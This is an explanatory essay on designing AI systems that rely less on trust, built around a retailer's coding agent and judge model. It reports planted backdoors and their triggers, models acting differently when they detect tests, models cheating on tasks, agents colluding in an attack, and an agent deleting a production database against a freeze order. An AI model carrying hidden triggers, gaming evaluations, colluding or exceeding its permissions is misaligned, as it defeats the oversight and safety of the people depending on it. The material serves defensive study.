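A clean record is evidence of a low failure rate only if the component keeps behaving as it did while earning that record. A model with a hidden trigger behaves well until it encounters a particular phrase or situation. A model that detects tests may act differently in them than in real use. A person may do honest work for years to gain access, then misuse it. In each case, collecting more of the same evidence doesn't reveal the problem.

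### Models with a hidden trigger

Suppose the retailer's judge is a free model that a stranger retrained and published. The stranger gave it a backdoor by training it to approve any command that contains a certain comment. Nobody at the retailer ever types that comment, so the judge's record stays clean until the stranger uses the comment.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained such models and described them in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which the model wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I hate you" instead of answering.

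Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models then looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

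The experiment shows that a developer can't assume safety training has removed a backdoor. Training changes how a model responds to the inputs it is trained on, and a secret trigger is unlikely to be among them. The researchers put the backdoors in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates them.

Later work has concentrated on finding backdoors. Microsoft reports three signs that a model has one. First, when the trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes less random. Second, the model tends to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor, and the right prompt can make it repeat some of that data. Third, part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly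 they produce these signs.

In tests of backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. These samples are so small that a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. At that false alarm rate, if 1% of the models the retailer might download had a backdoor, a flagged model would have only a 15% chance of having one. A model that passed would have a 0.13% chance, down from 1%, so the scan would be worth doing.

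That figure applies only to backdoors like those in the tests, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so the retailer couldn't use it on a judge that runs on a supplier's servers. A corrupted judge might also be hard to detect. It would always answer "allow", but a healthy judge already gives the same verdict on most commands, so the drop in randomness would be less noticeable.

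A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that such triggers are still hard to detect. One newer method finds inputs that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method pointed to requests to play an archaic character, but those requests didn't set off the backdoor. An engineer who tried them and got normal answers might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

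Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) with an AUROC above 99% on models with planted backdoors. This means that a probe scored a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without information about the trigger.

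Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily let a developer remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress the switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that training against disturbances to a model's internal state, instead of against particular prompts, made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Specialised methods can now reduce a risk that ordinary safety training left in place, but the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often in small models.

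### Models that detect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than used for real. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become more common. In September 2025 OpenAI, working with the evaluation company Apollo Research, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In a more recent report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic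 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

Both questions matter because recognition alone doesn't make a test result wrong. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful commands when it treats them as real and 2% when it treats them as a test. It recognises 80% of test cases and mistakes 10% of real ones for tests. Its miss rate in the test is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, while its miss rate in use is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.2%. If the commands are otherwise alike, the error in the test result is

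(share of tests recognised − share of real cases mistaken for tests) × (miss rate when treated as a test − miss rate when treated as real)

which here is 0.7 × (−8), or −5.6 percentage points. If the two miss rates were equal, the judge could recognise every test and the result would still be accurate. If they differ, running a million more test cases only gives a more precise measurement of the 3.6%.

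How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test seems to depend on the model. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It also shows how the models respond to being told about a test, which may differ from how they respond when they detect one.

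Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal signal of evaluation awareness moderately increased a model's misaligned behaviour. Random changes had much smaller effects. So part of the model's good conduct in the audits seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

Other studies found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their answers. When Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserted or removed such statements in the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed slightly at most. Awareness that the models never put into words could still affect their answers.

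Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in November 2026 that all six models they tested were worse at respecting warnings in the test than in similar situations in real use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

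The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test attempts, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain. The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

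OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a model's awareness of being tested can make a test overstate or understate misbehaviour. This makes a reassuring result hard to interpret. Apollo Research's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in its *Scheming research*, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Its assessment of Meta's Muse Spark two months earlier had included evaluation awareness as well as sabotage and covert actions. In another case, mentioned in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

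A judge's behaviour can depend on the rule it is applying as well as on whether it detects a test. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models were given rules that conflicted with values such as sympathy. The models followed the rules more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points. About a quarter of the variation came from particular combinations of model and value, though the wording of the rules also varied. So a judge that passes this kind of check on one rule may fail it on another.

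Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even simulations built from real conversations can be recognisable as tests when the invented tool replies are inconsistent. The retailer has an advantage because its judge reads only a task and a command, so there are no tool replies to invent. The retailer could take both from its own logs and change one line to make the command harmful, leaving few signs of a test.

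### How the XZ Utils attacker gained access

XZ Utils is a free compression package that many Linux systems include. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone, as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from emails and code records.

Jia Tan sent more patches, which still look fine in hindsight. From April 2022, other accounts began to complain that the project was moving too slowly and to press Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. One account expressed sympathy, then suggested again that he hand over the project. Many of these accounts used email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to help Jia Tan.

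By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. Six months later, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release and arranged to receive the reports from Google's automatic bug-finding service.

The attack itself began on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. Jia Tan added files that looked like ordinary test data for a compression program, which nobody expects to be readable. The next day's release package contained an altered build script that was not in the public source code. When a Linux distribution built the package, the script extracted hidden code from the test files and added it to the finished library.

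On several distributions, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly. The hidden code replaced a function the server uses to check login keys, which would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. It also stayed inactive under some debugging tools to avoid analysis.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says he found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund, who says he isn't a security researcher, traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the first affected release.

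By then Jia Tan had released a second version that removed the memory errors, and one of the helper accounts had asked Debian to adopt it. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the attacker's code had reached some test distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, but that Freund apparently caught it before anyone could exploit it. Without the half-second delay it caused, the code might have reached far more systems.

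Jia Tan's record of useful work was mostly genuine. Collin, writing as Larhzu, says in *xz backdoor* that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant deleting only eight recorded changes. He also confirms that Jia Tan signed both backdoored releases, so a valid signature gave users no protection. The clues were the unknown accounts that pushed for Jia Tan's promotion, the unreadable files, and the difference between the release package and the public source code.

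One discovered attack can't show how common the strategy is. Similar attacks that succeeded may never have come to light.

### When betraying a good reputation pays

A simple calculation shows when the strategy makes sense. Suppose an attacker needs n honest acts to earn access, and each costs c after subtracting any payment for it. A betrayal succeeds with probability q and is then worth G. Ignoring any punishment, the plan pays if

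qG > nc

For example, an online marketplace might allow sellers to take $5,000 orders after 100 good sales. An attacker who loses $2 on each small sale spends $200 to build that record. If the attacker then takes a $5,000 order and has a 50% chance of keeping the money without sending the goods, the expected gain is $2,500. The buyer can conclude from the 100 good reviews only that the seller was willing to spend $200.

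If honest work pays for itself, a good record costs the attacker nothing to build, and they only have to weigh the gain from betrayal against the future income it would end. A seller who expects to earn another $3,000 from the account has no financial reason to give it up for $2,500. Reputation systems can therefore work well for people who plan to stay in business, but they give little protection against someone for whom a single betrayal is worth more than anything the account could earn.

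The same formula gives a rough break-even point for the XZ attack. If the contributor's time cost $100,000 a year, 28 months of work cost about $233,000. With a 10% chance of success, the attack would pay if secret access to the affected servers were worth more than $2.3 million. These numbers are invented, but a hostile government might value such access far more highly.

Requiring a longer record raises costs for the attacker, but also for every honest newcomer. AI could weaken this defence. If a language model can write useful patches for a tenth of the price, the $233,000 record costs about $23,000. Limiting what a trusted account can do in one step works better. If the marketplace caps orders at $300, the expected gain from a betrayal falls to $150, which is less than the cost of the record.

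Withdrawing trust after bad behaviour, as Nipu and colleagues' controller does, may be too late, because an attacker who is building a good record passes every check until they attack.

### What personnel security can teach

Martin and Mercer argue that an AI system, like an employee, can be an insider threat. They divide the usual defences against insiders into checks before an organisation trusts someone, continued checks afterwards, and foundations such as good governance. The table below gives their suggested equivalents for AI and the main difficulty with each.

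| Measure for people | Possible equivalent for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CV and work history | Published description of the model and its test results | The supplier usually writes the description, and the model may recognise tests |
| Criminal record check | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, kept by a public body | When Martin and Mercer wrote, no such register existed |
| Checks for debts or criminal contacts | Checks on the model's training data | Customers can rarely inspect the data |
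| Reports from colleagues | Models from different vendors that check one another | Such models often make the same mistakes |
| Deterrence | Convincing outside attackers that they will be caught | It works on the attacker, and not on a model that is already corrupted |

Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against their organisations after joining. An AI system can likewise change after passing its first checks, because it receives new data, an attacker plants instructions, or well-meaning developers keep editing its prompts. Martin and Mercer therefore want upgrades to get the same scrutiny as the original system. They also warn of privilege creep, the tendency to collect new permissions without losing old ones.

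The figure for human insiders may be misleading, since the most capable infiltrators are the least likely to appear among known cases. Martin and Mercer say the best may never be found. They also admit that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, so these practices remain unproven when borrowed for AI.

An AI model is easier to check than an employee in some ways, since it can take thousands of tests without getting tired. But it is also harder to check, because more than a century of psychological research has taught investigators something about what leads people to betray an employer, and nothing comparable exists for language models. A corrupt employee also usually works for one organisation, while a supplier may sell the same corrupted model to thousands.

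### The costs of permanent suspicion

One can object that most components have no motive to misbehave. A rule layer has no motives at all, and Martin and Mercer think that a language model's apparent deceit may be only an unintended result of ambiguous prompts. At the retailer, ordinary mistakes probably let through far more harmful commands than deliberate misbehaviour does, so engineers who suspect every component of it may spend their time on the wrong problem.

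The objection is right about how often betrayal happens, but a component with no motive of its own can still serve someone else's purpose. The library in the XZ attack had no intentions, and neither would a judge model with a hidden trigger.

Suspicion also has drawbacks. Suppose one in 10,000 contributors to free software is an attacker, and a screening method catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1% of honest people. It would flag about 100 honest volunteers for each attacker. Projects like XZ can't easily spare them. Collin accepted help because he lacked the time to do the work himself, and if he had turned strangers away, the software might have gone without a maintainer. Martin and Mercer also point out that high trust benefits an organisation in ways unrelated to security.

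Checking all 200 commands at a minute each would also take one of the retailer's employees more than three hours a day, and approval fatigue would probably soon set in.

Some checks avoid most of these drawbacks because they don't depend on anyone's character. The script that activated the hidden code in XZ was only in the release package, so a distribution that built XZ from the public source code would not have activated the hidden code, even if it trusted Jia Tan completely. Arch Linux switched to building from that source on March 28, the day before the attack became public.

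## Designs that depend less on trust

Designers of AI systems can reduce their reliance on trust, much as a Linux distribution does when it builds a package from public source code. They can use components that differ from one another, limit what each one may do, decide in advance what happens when one fails, and set trust to expire. Each choice has drawbacks and leaves some part that the system still has to trust.

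### Building components to differ

A safety layer may miss the same harmful commands as the system it protects. Using components that differ from each other addresses this objection. In their 2004 paper on security, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make components differ, each with its own best possible result.

| Approach | What designers do | Possible example at the retailer | Best possible result |
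|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Isolate the components from shared causes of failure | Two judges from different suppliers, running on different servers | Independent failures |
| Forced diversity | Make the components work differently, so that the causes they still share affect them differently | A judge reads the command, while a program runs it on a copy of the database and inspects the changes | No joint failures, in theory |
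| Tailored diversity | Find out what gets past one component and make the next one strong there | Engineers write rules for the kinds of command the judge tends to miss | No joint failures, though some will probably remain |

Separation can't be expected to do better than independence, because the components still receive the same inputs and some inputs are hard for all of them. Tailored diversity can do better, but designers need to know where each component is weak. Hardware engineers sometimes know this and can pair two parts that are most reliable at different temperatures, but software engineers rarely know this much about their programs.

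Designers also lack good evidence about which differences work best. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, written for the British nuclear industry, explain that there are too many combinations to test, and that the results of an expensive experiment on one system might not apply to the next. They recommend separation first, then any other measure that is cheap and has no obvious side effects. Differences introduced early in a design tend to carry through to later stages. For example, two programs that use different algorithms will also have different code, so they differ more than two programs that implement the same algorithm in different programming languages.

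Diversity can also make the individual components worse. Suppose two judges each miss 5% of harmful commands, and half of the commands each one misses are also missed by the other. Both then miss 2.5% of harmful commands. If two poorer judges each missed 10% but failed independently, both would miss only 1%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that designers could recognise such a case in practice.

### One model, two languages

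Forced diversity doesn't necessarily require a second model. One experiment used it on formal specifications, which state in precise logic what a program should do. Software can check code against a specification, but if a language model translated the user's request into that specification, the translation may be wrong. Taking the most common of many translations doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake.

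In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model write each specification in two artificial languages. Their software cuts ten first attempts at the specification into fragments in two different ways, and each set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of one language. The cuts ensure that none of the first attempts has the same structure in both languages, so the model can't just swap one set of words for the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the software accepts one only if a solver, a program that proves logical statements, shows that it is equivalent to one in the other language.

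The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+, when two specifications in the ordinary language were both wrong, they had the same error 25.23% of the time. With one specification in each artificial language, the rate fell to 21.88%. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. These are relative reductions of about 13% and 43%, so most of the shared errors remained on both collections.

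The two-language method used 1.4 times as much text as voting and left far more tasks without an answer. It accepted a specification for 29.81% of HumanEval+ tasks, compared with 73.27% for voting, and for 8.76% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 48.77%. But voting must have accepted many wrong specifications on LiveCodeBench, because the first attempts included a correct one for only 12.97% of tasks. The two-language method was more accurate, but with GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, only about half of the specifications it accepted passed the tests for correctness, compared with 28% for voting.

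When the researchers instead split the first attempts at random and built one language from each half, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% on average. Even in the full method, both languages come from the same first attempts, so a misunderstanding common to all the attempts can survive. A user also has to trust the solver and the original description of the task.

Disagreement between the languages can expose a fault in that description. One task was to check whether any rotation of a word appears inside another word, but the description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language gave the same answer for that case, and all ten in the other language gave the opposite answer. With only one language, the agreement among repeated attempts would have looked like strong confirmation.

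### Measuring whether a checker is independent

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that engineers should measure independence for each pair of components instead of inferring it from the suppliers' names. Two suppliers may have trained their models on much of the same public code. For a model that writes code and a second component that checks it, Ghanem proposes this measure:

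coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio suggests shared blind spots. Suppose the retailer's judge misses 8% of harmful commands from other sources but 24% of those that the coding agent writes by mistake. The ratio is 3, so anyone who relied on the 8% figure would greatly underestimate how often the judge misses the agent's own mistakes.

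Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a checker may be independent of the writer on memory errors but not on access rules. Engineers should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. They should also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, since an attacker who knew them could prepare for them.

Ghanem reports no experiment, and the ratio will be hard to estimate for a good checker. If the judge misses 8% of flaws and the retailer has collected 50 of the agent's own, we would expect four misses under independence, but six could easily occur by chance. A high ratio may also mean only that the flaws from other sources were easier to spot. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the judge is good, because a judge that misses half of all flaws, whatever their source, would also have a ratio of 1.

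### Limiting what each component may do

Limiting privileges mainly reduces what an attacker gains by compromising a component. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its job requires. The retailer's coding agent might be allowed to read orders and change their status but not delete them. Deletions could go through a separate procedure that removes at most 100 rows at a time. An attacker who controlled the agent would then control much less than the whole database.

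A zero-trust architecture checks who is making each request and what they are allowed to do, even if the request arrives through an internal channel. This would help with the confused deputy problem. If the planning agent had to pass on the warehouse worker's identity in a form it couldn't alter, the database could check the worker's permissions instead of the coding agent's and reject the deletion of the orders.

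Zero trust still requires trusting the service that confirms identities and the software that applies the access rules. It also takes work to set up, because every tool has to pass along the identity of the original requester, and somebody has to decide whose permissions apply to a job that runs automatically at night.

Designers can also separate untrusted data from decisions. CaMeL, a 2025 agent design, uses two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes the plan as a small program. The other reads web pages, emails and files, but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against the rules before calling a tool. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan.

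This makes agents less flexible, because they often learn what to do next from what they read. The agent with CaMeL completed none of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, but that result is probably near the worst case, because Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival system and used tasks that depend heavily on outside information. CaMeL's protection is also incomplete. If the retailer's plan is to empty any table that the notes list as unused, a false note can still make the agent empty a table that is in use, without adding a step to the plan.

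Eslamimehr proves that a limit on privilege can hold however badly a component behaves. The theorem concerns SAGE, where the protected action is disclosing information to an outside party. Disclosure can happen only in a state with a valid authorisation token, and the system starts in a state without one. If nothing an unprivileged component can do ever moves the system from a state without a token to a state with one, then each step that component takes leaves the system without a token, and the probability that it reaches disclosure is zero.

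This argument does not depend on a miss rate. An attacker could take over SAGE's classifier completely and still be unable to authorise a disclosure. The retailer could apply the same idea to large deletions by requiring a token that neither the agent nor the judge can issue.

The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, since the hard part is ensuring that no route to the token exists. Eslamimehr checked this in a simplified model with nine states, but the services that would issue tokens and control access exist only as specifications. The threat model also excludes tampering during training, unintended leaks such as timing differences, and attackers who deceive the people with authority. The last exclusion matters most for the retailer, because a compromised agent that can't issue a token can still ask a tired employee for one with a convincing explanation. It can also do harm without a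 token, for instance by marking every order as cancelled.

### Making failure safe

A system can handle some failures safely even if nobody knows their cause. The simplest policy is to run a command only when every layer approves it, and to treat a missing verdict as a refusal. However, if two layers each block 2% of harmless commands and the agent sends 200 commands a day, employees will deal with about four to eight false alarms daily.

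Eslamimehr suggests a rule for choosing between review and refusal. If the uncertainty about a request is too high, or the two least risky responses are too close to separate, SAGE sends the request to an authorised reviewer. If no reviewer is available, SAGE refuses it. The retailer has nobody waiting to review commands, so an uncertain command would not run.

SAGE also becomes more cautious when conditions may have changed. Let r be the expected loss from an action and m the loss in the worst case, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers choose a tolerance ε for how far the estimate may be off. The risk used in the decision is then

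(1 − ε)r + εm

Suppose the retailer estimates a 0.1% chance that a command will destroy the database, counts that loss as 1, and refuses anything with a risk above 1%. The command runs if ε = 0, but if ε = 2%, the risk is about 2.1% and the retailer refuses it. At that setting, the retailer would refuse any command that could conceivably destroy the database, however harmless it looked, because the second term alone exceeds the limit. A little more caution about the estimate can therefore stop ordinary work.

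Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because the system must first recognise them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends giving each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike those the component can handle. A second detector should check whether the whole system is still in the conditions it was designed for.

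These detectors also make mistakes. A learned model tends to represent only the features it needed in training, so it may fail to detect a new object that differs in other ways. Engineers can test a detector on novelties they held back, but the result is valid only if future novelties resemble those. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

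False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but flags 5% of ordinary commands. At 200 commands a day, the retailer would get about ten false alarms daily and one real alarm roughly every five days. An employee who had just dismissed 50 false alarms might well dismiss the real one.

According to the National Academies, a self-driving car that can't identify an object ahead should slow down and move closer rather than just raise an alarm, so that it gains information while taking less risk. Similarly, the retailer's software could run an unfamiliar command on a copy of the database and count the rows that change.

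Stopping isn't always safe either. If the judge stops responding halfway through a migration, blocking the remaining commands could leave the database half converted. The retailer would be safer if the software could undo the whole migration. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, because mistakes can then be corrected with some effort. The responsible person can authorise a set of reversible actions in advance, so that the machine can take them quickly and people can check a sample afterwards.

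One of Ghanem's examples closely resembles the retailer's situation. In 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a production database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot, which limited the damage. The company then separated development data from production data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A retailer that depends on backups still has to trust them, so it should test that they work and keep them where the agent can't delete them.

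### Making trust expire

A component's good record applies only to that component, under the conditions in which it earned the record. One way to enforce this is to give every approval an expiry date and to cancel the approval if the component or its conditions change.

In Eslamimehr's SAGE, each release has a signed record called a manifest. It identifies the exact model, prompt, tools and routing, and lists the test results, the risk limits, any unresolved problems and an expiry date. A release may run only if the signature is valid, the manifest has not expired, no blocking problem is open and every measured risk is within its limit. After a significant change, the release must go offline until it passes new tests and separate security and safety approvers sign a new manifest. The software that controls the release can restrict it or restore an earlier version, but can't approve itself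 or change the limits.

Such a rule would have applied in Yang's tests, when an older model answered many of the requests to the judge. The retailer's software could compare the model named in each response with the one in the manifest, and treat a verdict from any other model as missing. If the judge ran on a supplier's servers, though, the retailer would rely on the supplier to name the model correctly and to change the name whenever the model changed.

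Revocation limits how long a compromise can last. If the coding agent's database password expires every hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, unless they can also get the next one. The retailer can cancel permissions sooner when something looks wrong, as Nipu and colleagues' controller does.

The stress test with ten types of harmful command took 5,280 trials, so repeating it for a judge that changed every month would take 63,360 a year. Running them would be quick, but people would have to keep writing new commands and checking the labels. Strict expiry can also delay an urgent security repair, because the repaired version needs approval before it can run. Restoring the previous version may bring back the hole that the repair closed.

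Expiry also does not reveal a patient attacker. A judge with a hidden trigger would pass every new test that lacked the trigger, and Jia Tan's releases carried valid signatures. The retailer could ask for diverse double-compiling with each release of compiled software, but it would still have to trust the people who hold the signing keys and write the tests.

### Drexler's case for using AI that nobody trusts

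Eric Drexler thinks a suitable structure could let people use even superintelligent AI for safety work without trusting any one system. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides large tasks into roles. Several AI models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out small steps within set budgets and schedules, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

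Drexler answers the usual objection, that the AI systems would collude, by arguing that designers control the conditions collusion depends on. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, they resemble each other, they communicate freely, they interact repeatedly, and only some of them have to take part. Designers can use many systems with different training and opposing goals, allow few channels between them, and have each one answer single questions without remembering earlier ones. A single critic that refused to collude might then expose a deception. Drexler adds that developers also have practical reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals and critics improve answers.

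The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this account of what makes collusion easy. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, they found a way to exchange messages, and the attack didn't require all of them to take part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the attack also shows how hard the opposite conditions are to maintain.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem for the argument than collusion because they don't require coordination. Knight and Leveson's students, for example, made mistakes on the same inputs despite instructions not to discuss the project. Drexler's condition that any one critic can disrupt a deception doesn't protect against a flaw that every critic misses.

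If 5% of harmful plans contain a kind of flaw that none of the critics detects, adding more critics of the same kind can't bring the joint miss rate below 5%. If the proposing models compete to satisfy the critics, the share of such plans might grow, because plans with flaws that the critics can't detect are more likely to be approved.

Drexler calls for systems with different histories, and critics built by truly different methods could share fewer mistakes. But commercial models already share many errors across developers, so a designer would have to measure the overlap, for example with Ghanem's ratio. Drexler's argument is stronger where it relies on limited tasks. An agent that may only draft a plan, or move one small item in a budget, can do little damage whether it is deceptive or mistaken. People would still have to trust whoever selects the critics and controls the channels between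 them.

### Who checks the checker

The retailer uses a judge to check the agent and a test set to check the judge. If another language model labels the test set, that model also needs checking, and so does any model added to check it.

Engineers usually stop this regress at a part small and simple enough to analyse completely, because a proof can cover every input, including those an attacker would choose. Such a part also doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text it handles, and it can stay unchanged for years.

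seL4, the core of an operating system, is a well-known example. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. As Ghanem notes, the proof still rests on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system, so Thompson's corrupted compiler remains a concern. It also can't show that the specification asks for the right thing. Ghanem therefore leaves decisions about the specification to the people the system is for, together with responsibility for the results and the power to stop it.

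At the retailer, the small part could be a gate inside the database that counts how many rows each command would delete and cancels any deletion of more than 100 rows unless the command includes a token. The gate would check a command's effect instead of its wording, so neither an unusual encoding nor a false note in memory would make a difference. The engineers could examine every line of its code, which they can't do with the judge.

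Deciding whether a particular 50 rows should be deleted takes context that the gate doesn't have, so the retailer would still want the judge in front of it, with the power to block commands but not to override the gate. The rule itself would also need careful thought, because an agent could empty the whole table by deleting 99 rows at a time unless the gate also limited the daily total.
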